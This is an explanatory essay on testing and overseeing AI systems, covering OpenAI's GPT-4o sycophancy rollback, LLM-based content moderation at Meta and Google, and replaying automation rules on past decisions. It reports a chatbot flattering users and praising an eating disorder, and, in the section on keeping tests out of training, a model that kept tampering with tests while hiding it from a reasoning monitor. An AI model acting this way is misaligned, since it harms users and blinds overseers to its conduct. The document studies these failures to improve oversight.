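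Besides complimenting people excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote.

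### What changed in training

In one stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This data is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that the company focused too much on short-term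 feedback.

This explanation is plausible, but neither post-mortem reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, questions the habit of blaming sycophancy on human preference data. The reasons OpenAI's review process missed the problem are clearer.

### Four kinds of check, and none for sycophancy

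| Check before release | Outcome for the April update | What it could reveal about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | Little, because none of them tracked it |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Did not stop it | Little, because they mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare the results | Users seemed to like it | Whether users approved, which flattery can increase |
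| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model was slightly off | The most, but nobody explicitly named the problem |

OpenAI judged the A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training, so the tests were less independent of the training than they looked. A model trained to earn approval will probably get more of it in a trial, whether or not its answers are better. Testing on more users would not have solved this, because it would only have measured their approval more precisely.

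OpenAI's expert testers are experienced staff who know the Model Spec. They talk to a new model at length and judge how it behaves, which the company calls "vibe checks." Some of them were worried about the new model's changed tone and style. But OpenAI had no figure for how often the old and new versions flattered people, so it had only a vague impression to weigh against a set of good scores. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

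Tests for sycophancy already existed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces them back to work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) describes a later test by Sharma and colleagues, which checks whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user says, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." But a model can stick to its answers about chemistry and still encourage someone to quit their job in a rage, so these tests might have missed much of what went wrong in April, and OpenAI could not have relied on one alone to determine whether the model was sycophantic.

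OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a fault lasting even a few days could affect many people.

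### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

In the longer post-mortem, OpenAI said that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch;
- block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good;
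- give experts' hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some new versions before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI kept the first promise quickly. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published that August, gives sycophancy scores on a fixed set of messages that could provoke a bad answer. On this scale, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials on real conversations, the faster GPT-5 model was sycophantic less often than GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

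These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. In the card's section on sycophancy, OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced the training scores and the test results. If it did, part of the improvement could come from the model learning which kinds of sycophancy the grader misses. The trial on real conversations helps because it used fresh questions, but if the same grader scored it, the same kinds of sycophancy would be missed there too.

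The model safety and health sections of OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contain no general sycophancy score, but they include tests of emotional reliance, in which a simulated user talks to the model over many turns. In August 2026 OpenAI published a separate safety card for an update to GPT-5.6, in keeping with its promise to explain smaller launches. For GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI reported "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so some behaviour tests can now stop a model before staff use it. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether a tester's impression can also stop a model, because a quietly delayed launch leaves no public trace.

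Outside researchers now measure sycophancy too, but on different scales from OpenAI's. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each through its consumer app and through the interface that programmers use. As the title indicates, sycophancy differs between the two, so test results from one may not apply to the other. Companies can also choose comparisons that favor their own models. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, complains that Google's report on that model switches between two older models as the baseline so that the new one always looks better, and calls sycophancy the clearest case.

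### Should one tester's doubt stop a release?

OpenAI's post-mortems don't say how many testers were uneasy about the April update, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that information, it is hard to judge, even in hindsight, whether OpenAI should have listened to them. GPT-4o had five major updates in a year, including this one, and if testers had also found the other four slightly off, their unease about this one would have been weak evidence of a problem.

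Giving every tester a veto would stop too many good releases. Suppose ten testers each object to a good update 10% of the time, independently of one another. At least one of them would object to 65% of good updates. Requiring three objections to stop a release would block only 7% of good updates. But if each tester had a 40% chance of noticing a real problem, the three-objection rule would let 17% of bad updates through, compared with less than 1% under the single veto.

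So no number of votes works very well if the only choices are to launch or to cancel. It makes more sense to let a single objection start an investigation. A false alarm then delays the launch by a few days, during which users keep the version they already have. In April 2025 such a delay would have done little harm, because the previous GPT-4o still worked well enough for OpenAI to go back to it.

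### Log the concern, sample for it, build a test

"Felt slightly off" is too vague to test, so the tester should first save the conversation, mark the reply that caused concern and describe a better one. Giving the old version the same messages would show whether the fault was new. Other testers may have described the same fault in different words, as the blender reviewers did.

Next, the team finds out how common the problem is. It can take a random sample of past conversations from users who allow their chats to be used this way, have both versions write the next reply, and ask reviewers to judge the replies without knowing which version wrote them. If sycophantic replies had doubled from 5% to 10%, reviewers would need to read about 430 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At two minutes a reply, that is about 29 hours of reading, or a day's work for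 four people.

OpenAI now does something similar on a much larger scale. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and used automatic graders to look for banned content and misconduct. To check the method, it also had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own replies. The estimated rates of banned content were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the real ones. The method works best for fairly common problems. For rare and serious harms, such as praising an eating disorder, the team has to write the test conversations itself. The method also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how a flattering chatbot might draw somebody further into a delusion over several weeks.

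If the sample confirms the concern, the team can write a repeatable test for it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* adapts a good design from a benchmark called ELEPHANT, using personal disputes that people posted online for others to judge. The test gives the model each story twice, once from the perspective of the person in the right and once from that of the person at fault. A model that tells both of them they did nothing wrong is being sycophantic, and detecting this doesn't require an LLM judge. ELEPHANT also scores whether a model validates the user's feelings, avoids giving clear guidance or accepts a mistaken framing of the problem, but those scores depend on an LLM judge.

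Like the shop's refund test, the sycophancy test also needs cases where the model should do the opposite, which here means agreeing with the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* distinguishes models that give up a correct answer under pressure from models that give up a wrong one.

The team should set the acceptable score before it sees the results, and name someone to make the decision by a fixed date. Otherwise an investigation can continue until the people who want to launch prevail. Sometimes there will be no reliable test by that date. That is when OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative concerns matters most, and a saved set of alarming conversations supports those concerns much better than a reviewer's feeling alone.

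### Why the test should stay out of training

Training a model on a good test, by penalising every failure until the failures stop, can go wrong. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes how this happened in a small training run that was not part of any product. Google applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working out an answer. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program.

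Over the run, the language of cheating in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the language would have wrongly thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If actual cheating rose in proportion to its signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

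The penalty had discouraged the model from writing about shortcuts, but taking them could still earn a reward. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was only one small run, but OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught models to hide their intentions.

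Google's rule is to avoid training directly against its monitors. It uses what they find to repair the training tasks, so that a shortcut no longer earns a reward. Another option is to teach the model to admit its shortcuts. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues first trained a model to acknowledge when a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, had influenced its answer. They then rewarded it for following misleading hints. The model still cheated, but only 6% of its answers were cheats that went undetected, compared with 88% without the first step.

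Penalising sycophantic answers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, is safer than penalising reasoning, because the answer is what reaches the user. It can still go wrong if the grader's definition of sycophancy is too narrow. A grader that mostly detects words like "brilliant" could produce a model that scores better but still calmly endorses a terrible business plan that loses a customer her savings.

To find out, the team needs a test that was not used in training. As with the examples for an LLM judge, it can hold back some of the recorded failures, preferably ones that involve different situations and have a different grader. People should also audit a random sample of the new model's answers. The team has to keep adding new cases, because even a held-back test becomes less reliable if the team always chooses the version that scores best on it.

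Tests from outside the company also help, because its developers are less likely to have trained on them. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, a security company that measured how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%, and several other companies' models had rates of 10% or more.

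## Content moderation: using disagreements to rewrite the rules

OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it, whereas social media companies often check millions of posts against rules that turn out to be vague or incomplete. *Content moderation* means deciding which posts break a platform's rules and what to do about them. A platform can have two people, or a person and a model, judge the same post independently. If their verdicts differ, the platform learns more by finding out why than by just picking one, because the rule itself may be at fault.

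### Three disputes and three repairs

Suppose a neighbourhood forum has the rule "Remove posts that encourage violence", and its two moderators disagree about three posts.

| Post | Why the verdicts differ | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Park here again and I'll break your legs" | One moderator removes it. The other skims it and keeps it | A mistake | Correct the verdict, and train the moderator if it keeps happening |
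| "Somebody should take a hammer to the speed camera on Mill Road" | One removes it. The other keeps it because nobody would get hurt | An ambiguous rule | Define "violence" |
| "The man who services the speed camera lives at 14 Mill Road" | One removes it to protect the man. The other keeps it because it encourages nothing | A missing rule | Write a rule about private addresses |

To find out why two moderators disagree, the forum can ask each one separately which words in the rule led to their verdict. A moderator who made a mistake will usually correct it on rereading the post. If both cite the word "violence" but understand it differently, the rule is ambiguous. If a moderator wants a post removed but can't name a rule against it, the forum may need a new rule.

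The moderators disagree about the speed camera because nobody has decided whether violence includes damage to property. More training won't help them agree. A third moderator could break the tie, but the same disagreement would come up the next time somebody threatened to damage property.

The forum decides that property counts and drafts a new rule: "Remove posts that call on others to injure people or damage property." It then reruns its old cases and finds that the draft would let through "I'll break your legs", because the writer isn't calling on anybody else to do it. The final version reads:

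> Remove posts that threaten or call for injury to people or damage to property. Keep posts that only report or criticise such acts, and exaggerations that no reasonable reader would take literally.

The last clause protects posts like "somebody should take a hammer to my council tax bill". The forum also has to regrade its old verdicts about property, as it does after any rule change.

### A model as the second labeller

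OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a way to find ambiguous wording before moderators have to work with it. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the procedure doesn't depend on it:

1. Policy experts write a rule, pick a small number of example posts and label them.
2. The model labels the same posts from the written rule, without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the differences, ask the model to explain its labels, and clarify the rule where its wording caused the confusion.
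4. They repeat the second and third steps until they are satisfied with the rule.

OpenAI said this procedure cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours. It can also find gaps that a second expert would miss, because the model has only the written rule to go on, much like a newly hired moderator. Two experts who wrote a rule together know what they meant by "violence", so they may agree on every post even if the rule is poorly written.

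However, the model also has leanings from its training, so it may reach the experts' answer for reasons unrelated to the rule. As with the prompt for an LLM judge, the experts should also try the finished rule on new posts. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, point out that OpenAI published no details of its experiments, reporting only that GPT-4 performed almost as well as moderators with limited training and worse than experts.

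### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download and use to label content. A team writes its own policy and gives it to the model with each post. The model applies the policy and returns a label with its reasoning. The team can change a rule by editing the policy. With an ordinary *classifier*, which learns to sort posts from labelled examples, the team would have to collect new examples and retrain the model.

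OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. This is a strict measure, because the models had to judge each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every label was right. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each policy would score about 46%. GPT-5 Thinking, a general-purpose model of the time, scored 43.2%. Safety Reasoner, the internal OpenAI tool that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on, scored 52.2%.

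OpenAI also used two public test sets, scoring models by F1, which is high only if both precision and recall are high. *Precision* is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and *recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags (1 minus the miss rate). Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on the first set, slightly ahead of GPT-5 Thinking, and just under 80% on the second, slightly behind it.

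OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on all of a large platform's content. For its own products, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner should assess, so content they miss never reaches it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle harms, for teams with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where a well-explained label matters more than speed.

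The model's explanations can also mislead teams that use them to revise their rules. According to the technical report, the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. If it justifies a label by quoting a clause that doesn't exist, rewriting the real clauses won't help. An expert has to check that the confusion comes from the policy's text.

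### What Google found when its model and reviewers disagreed

Thomas and colleagues tested a language model on English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged under four policies. The model, from Google's PaLM 2 family, is several generations old. It disagreed with the reviewers on 5,896 of 80,000 verdicts, or 7.4%. The researchers then rejudged the comments in 100 of these disagreements for each policy.

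| Policy | Model was right | Reviewer was right | Not enough context to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 49 of 100 | 43 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Harassment | 43 of 100 | 47 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Election misinformation | 43 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Violent extremism | 34 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

The researchers agreed with the model in 169 of the 400 cases, so many of its apparent errors were mistakes by the reviewers. For example, one reviewer had apparently missed that "88" was a Nazi reference. These figures are rough because the researchers are not trained moderators.

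Other disagreements came from the policies. The model flagged false Covid claims under a misinformation policy that covered only elections and the census. A sentence stating the policy's scope might have prevented that. The extremism policy was deliberately cautious about any mention of terrorist groups, while the model gave more weight to context. If Google preferred the model's approach, it would have to change what the rule bans, because clearer wording would only make reviewers apply the cautious rule more consistently.

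Changing the rules wouldn't help with comments that lack context. In a separate check of the data, the researchers couldn't tell whether "Shoot that dirtbag horse!" was a threat or a remark about a video game. Showing labellers the rest of the conversation would fix this.

Clarifying rules also makes them longer, which can cause new errors. When Thomas and colleagues put all four policies, 40 clauses in total, into a single prompt, the model's accuracy on the last policy, election misinformation, fell from 98.3% to 84.6%. Newer models may handle long prompts better, but a team should still rerun its tests for every rule after lengthening one.

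### Filtering, fast removal and highlighting

The same study tested several ways of sharing work between the model and reviewers. In one live trial, the model ran in *shadow mode*, where it recorded verdicts that had no effect and people judged every post as usual. Users had reported these posts under more than 20 policies, and about 90% of the reports were unfounded. Over 30 days and 2,700 posts, the model could have removed 41.5% of the posts (about 1,120) from the queue while still passing on 95.1% of the roughly 270 violations. Reviewers would have missed about 13 violations.

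This is a useful saving, but much smaller than the researchers' simulation suggested. At about the same recall, the simulated filter removed at least 85% of harmless comments, whereas the live one would have removed about 46%. The live model had to cover all the policies with one prompt, and the researchers simplified the rules so that it would err on the side of sending posts to human reviewers.

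They tested fast removal, which they call "rapid escalation", only in simulation. The model removes clear violations without waiting for a reviewer. With the threshold set so that 95% of its removals were correct, the model caught 49% of harassment and almost all election misinformation. But half of the simulated comments broke the rules, compared with about a tenth of posts in the live queue. If a tenth of posts broke the rules, only about 69% of harassment removals would be correct at the same threshold. A platform that chose its threshold on a balanced test set would wrongly remove far more posts than it expected.

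In a second live trial, the model highlighted suspicious words for reviewers who had volunteered to use the feature, and the reviewers still made every decision. Over two weeks and more than 500 posts, their recall was 9 percentage points higher and their precision 11 points higher than in the previous two weeks, and they took about as long. These gains are large, but some of the improvement could have come from easier posts or from reviewers making more effort, since no comparison group worked without highlights during the same period.

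### Meta's move to AI enforcement

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is now giving language models much more of this work. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day and estimated that one or two in ten removals might have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, the company audited its automated systems, turned off those that made too many errors, and raised the confidence required to remove a post. By its count, mistakes in the United States fell by half.

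Meta disclosed in the same report that it had begun using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was "highly confident" that the posts broke no rules. Google had tested the same kind of filter in shadow mode. The filter frees reviewers for harder posts, but Meta gave no miss rate for it.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* announced that the company would move to more advanced models "over the next few years" and use less human review wherever software could easily do the job. Meta expanded its use of these models in March 2026. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says Meta will let AI take the lead only where it has outperformed the existing systems in every test. The new models cover languages spoken by 98% of people online. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, they caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made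 over 60% fewer mistakes.

Meta says people will still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions. Its examples are final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts and legally required reports to law enforcement.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising Financial Times reporting, says that language models replaced about half of human moderation requests at Meta in 2025. The company planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

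Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, so they can also learn the reviewers' mistakes. Thomas and colleagues measured a small version of this effect by giving their model five similar comments with verdicts as a guide. When they made one of the five verdicts wrong, accuracy on election misinformation fell from 98.2% to 94.0%. As reviewers judge fewer posts, Meta will have fewer new human verdicts to compare with the models' decisions, unless it keeps an audit sample.

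### The Oversight Board's reply, and results since

The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on disputed moderation decisions at Meta, replied within days of the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) see several possible benefits: fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, and better moderation in languages that Meta has served poorly. AI could also catch violations at a scale human reviewers can't match and spare them some of the most disturbing material.

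They are concerned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, that models can be biased or invent things, and that safeguards may not keep up with a fast-moving crisis. They also want Meta to collect more data on how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and to publish its test results.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has since put precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was still a mistake. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts the figures for the third quarter of 2025 above 90% and above 87%, so precision changed little on Facebook and probably improved on Instagram. These are global averages, so they can't show whether the models do badly in a particular language, which was one of the Board's questions.

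Meta also estimates how much rule-breaking content people still see. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. Wars and attacks produce more violent footage, so the rise doesn't show that the models failed. However, the Board most wants to see detailed results in such periods.

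Changes in how Meta labels its samples can also shift these estimates. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the rate of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise in late 2025 because the company changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. The report added that Meta would start using AI to help with the measurement, and that later reports would reflect this. Part of the improvement on Facebook could therefore come from a change in how Meta labelled the samples. Meta could check this by labelling the same posts with both the old and new methods.

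In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI models often misunderstood context, especially outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that some moderation teams had shrunk to a half or a third of their former size. Meta replied that its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more real violations. Both claims could be true, since systems that make 13% fewer mistakes on average could still do much worse in some languages. Meta hasn't disclosed how it ran the tests or what it counted as a mistake.

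### Appeals that no person sees

As AI makes more of the first decisions, appeals become one of the main ways a company learns that a person disagrees with its model. Thomas and colleagues advise against sending any appeal back to the model that made the original decision. That model will probably repeat its verdict, and the decision will then look confirmed in the records.

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to Infobae. The count doesn't show that each decision was wrong or that AI made it, and some of the increase may come from more people reporting to the group. Across all the platforms it monitors, the group knew of 296 cases with an appeal. It had evidence of a reply in only 98 of them, and it isn't known how many of those replies came from a person.

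In June 2026, the Oversight Board addressed the same problem when it raised "due process concerns" about disabled accounts (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). It asked for clearer explanations and more effective appeals, with human review of difficult cases. In one of the September cases covered in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026), Meta automatically closed both a user's report and the appeal, and removed the post only after the Board intervened.

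Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published in October, announces a study that will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It also asks the public how companies should route difficult posts to people and audit the models. In December the Board took another case, about an Instagram account that Meta had disabled. According to Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), the account's profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, and its name contained a racial slur.

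### Posts that exposed a bad rule

Some of the Oversight Board's cases show how a single disputed post can lead to a better rule. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* describes an AI-generated Instagram video that sexualised a woman. Her friend reported it and then appealed, but Meta left the video up. Meta's rule required a sign that the person shown had not consented. A report from the woman herself, the police or the media would have counted, but her friend's did not.

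Meta's rule made it very hard for anyone but the victim to get such a video removed, so training reviewers would not have helped. The Board ordered the video's removal and proposed treating AI-generated sexual impersonations as non-consensual by default. It also suggested letting users name trusted friends who could report on their behalf. Meta has to respond to such recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them.

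In an earlier case, the Board thought a whole rule was missing. Several users had reported a fake AI video of damaged buildings in Haifa, but Meta never reviewed it. Thubron reports in *Oversight Board urges Meta to toughen rules on AI-generated content and deepfakes* that the Board asked Meta to write a separate standard for AI-generated content in place of a patchwork of misinformation rules. Because a new standard would not have been enough to get the video reviewed, the Board also asked for better automatic detection.

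### Comparing the public's judgement with OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has also looked for disagreements with its own Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

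The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI separated *clarifications*, where people's preferences matched the Spec's intent but its wording was ambiguous, from *changes of principle*, where their preferences conflicted with the Spec.

It then tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposals. In one, a model suggested changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher realised from one conversation that people would want the model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but a researcher can't read the responses of a million people.

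LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update* lists what happened to three of the proposals:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic.
- **Rejected:** more freedom to write political content tailored to particular people or groups. Many participants supported this, but OpenAI feared large-scale, individualised political targeting.
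- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults, which participants also supported.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling the participants on political content. The participants judged one answer at a time, and a single message tailored to one voter may look harmless. The danger comes from sending millions of these messages, which nobody could see in the survey. But OpenAI never asked participants whether they would still want the change after considering that risk, so it doesn't know whether it overruled their settled view or only their first impression.

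### Why agreement doesn't make a rule right

The 80% figure doesn't show that 80% of the Model Spec is right. OpenAI chose the prompts, and all the participants could read English. The model that applied the Spec was also trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training and not from the Spec. The average could also be 80% even if one group of people consistently disagreed with the rest.

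Even perfect agreement would show only that people and models apply a rule in the same way. The neighbourhood forum could achieve it by removing every post that contains the word "kill". Both moderators and any model would agree, and they would all remove a gardener's advice on how to kill weeds. OpenAI's 2023 procedure could not detect this problem, because it starts from disagreements and there would be none. Meta's precision figure has a similar weakness, since it counts a removal as correct if the post broke Meta's policy, whether or not the policy is good.

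The forum would probably first hear about the problem from the gardener. It could find out sooner by letting moderators record objections to a rule separately from their verdicts. A moderator who removes the weed-killing advice could then note that the rule requires removal but is wrong in this case. Without somewhere to write that, her decision would go into the records as further evidence that the rule works.

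## Trying an automation rule on past decisions before using it

Before the online shop lets a new rule skip reviews, it can *replay* the rule on last year's cases, which its staff have already decided. For each case, the shop checks whether the rule would have skipped the review and, if so, whether the outcome would have matched the reviewer's decision. The test affects no customers and takes almost no work if the records are good.

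Bindschaedler and colleagues did this with 271,035 recorded cases from three public collections:

- 33,056 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code. AI agents had written these, and people had approved or rejected them.
- 236,532 machine-translated passages for Wikipedia articles, which editors had either published unchanged or corrected first.
- 1,447 writing suggestions from a language model, which people had accepted, edited or rejected.

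The replay went through the cases in date order, so it used only earlier decisions for each case. The translations had no dates, so the researchers used file order instead. They tested two ways of skipping a review. One reuses an earlier decision when the same case comes up again, and the other lets a supposedly low-risk class of cases through without review.

### Reusing an earlier decision

Two pull requests count as the same case if they make the same changes to the same project, under the same policy and with the same test results. The researchers ignore trivial differences such as line endings but don't accept near matches. Their design also requires the earlier reviewer's authority to still be valid. The public records don't show who had authority, so the replay shows only how often reuse might be possible.

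Pull requests rarely repeat, and reusing past decisions skipped only 0.9% of their reviews. It skipped 16.8% of translation reviews and 72.0% of writing suggestion reviews. But the reused decision differed from the recorded one in about 32% of the skipped translation reviews and 38% of the skipped writing suggestion reviews.

Those rates are high for exact matches, probably because the matches left things out. For writing suggestions, the researchers compared the preceding text and the prompt template but not the suggestion itself, so a "yes" to one suggestion could be reused for a different one. For translations, they compared the original passage and the two languages but not the software's draft. Editors with different tastes can also disagree about the same draft.

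The shop would have the same problem if it matched cases by the customer's message alone. Two customers might write "Can I get my money back?", one about a full-price kettle and the other about a clearance blender. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider reuse safe only if the match includes everything that could affect the decision, or if another check covers whatever it omits.

### Skipping a whole class of cases

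The researchers then added two rules. The first approves pull requests that change only documentation, such as a user guide. The second publishes a translated passage unchanged if it is short, comes from a subject area classed as low-risk, and passes checks on its vocabulary and structure.

| | Pull requests | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews skipped by reuse alone | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
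| Reviews skipped by reuse and the rule | 8.5% | 25.0% | No rule tested |
| Disagreements as a share of all cases | About 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
| Disagreements as a share of skipped reviews | About 1% | About 42% | About 38% |

For pull requests, reuse and the documentation rule would together have skipped about 2,800 reviews. People had decided differently from the automation in only about 30 of them.

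The translation rule did badly. It skipped a further 8.21% of reviews and added 5.20 percentage points of disagreement. The increase in disagreement looks small because it is a share of all translations, but editors had corrected about 63% (5.20 ÷ 8.21) of the drafts that the rule would have published unchanged. The paper doesn't report how often editors corrected drafts in general, so the short drafts may have been no safer than the rest.

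One reason for the contrast may be that a file's location is strongly related to what a change can break, while a sentence's length is only weakly related to the quality of its translation.

The researchers could trace the problem to the rule because each replayed decision came with a record of how the system had reached it. With only the combined disagreement rate of 42%, they would not have known that decisions made by reuse differed from the editors' about 32% of the time, and those made by the rule about 63% of the time. If the shop records which rule let each draft through, it can switch off a bad rule and keep the others.

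### Errors that the translation checks couldn't catch

Suppose the software translates the French photo caption "Vue du pont depuis la rive" as "View of the bridge since the bank". This translation could pass all the checks, because the caption is short, "bridge" is the right word for "pont", and the structure matches the original. But an editor would change it to "View of the bridge from the riverbank".

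Bindschaedler and colleagues searched the 25,004 translations where skipping review would have changed the decision for patterns that would show what editors had corrected. They found three types of correction that the rule's checks couldn't have prompted. Editors had smoothed awkward phrasing in 1,768 cases, moved phrases in 1,531, and replaced specialist terms in 145.

Together these make up only 13.8% of the disagreements, and the rest remain unexplained. The search also covered disagreements caused by reuse, and nobody checked its labels by hand. So it gives examples of what the checks missed, but it can't show which problems were most common. A team that wanted to repair the rule would have to read a random sample of the corrections and sort the failures into categories, as Nurture Boss did with its conversations.

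### What a rule has to declare

Bindschaedler and colleagues would let a rule skip reviews only if the policy specifies four things about the rule. The table's contents come from the paper, except for the documentation rule's missed errors and both ways of undoing a decision, which are illustrations.

| What the policy must state | Documentation rule | Short-translation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases it applies to | Changes only to files on an approved list | Short passages from subject areas classed as low-risk |
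| What its checks cover | The project's other automated checks | Length, vocabulary and structure |
| What its checks don't cover | Instructions that are false or dangerous | Awkward phrasing, word order and some specialist terms |
| How to undo a decision | Restore the old file | Restore the old article, though people may already have read the wrong version |

The third row is the easiest to leave out, because people who write a rule usually think about what it checks. But once somebody has written "doesn't check whether the translation reads well", the team knows to check its records for how often editors make corrections for that reason. It can do this before it switches the rule on.

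A complete declaration doesn't make a rule safe. The translation rule could have had one and still been wrong 63% of the time by the editors' standards. A team needs the declaration to know which errors to look for, and it needs the replay to find out how common those errors are.

### Why past agreement isn't enough

The documentation rule agreed with reviewers about 99% of the time, but the researchers say, with good reason, that past agreement alone isn't enough to authorise a rule.

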